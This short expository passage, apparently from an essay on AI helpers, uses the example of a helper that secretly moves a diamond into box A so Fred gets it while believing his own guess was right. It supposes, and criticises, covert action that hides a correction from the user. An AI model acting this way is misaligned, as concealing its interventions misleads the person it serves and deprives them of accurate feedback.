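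A system that secretly corrects people's mistakes also deprives them of experience they could learn from. If Fred's helper quietly moves the diamond into box A, Fred gets what he asked for and what he wanted, but he concludes that he guessed correctly and will trust the same kind of guess next time.
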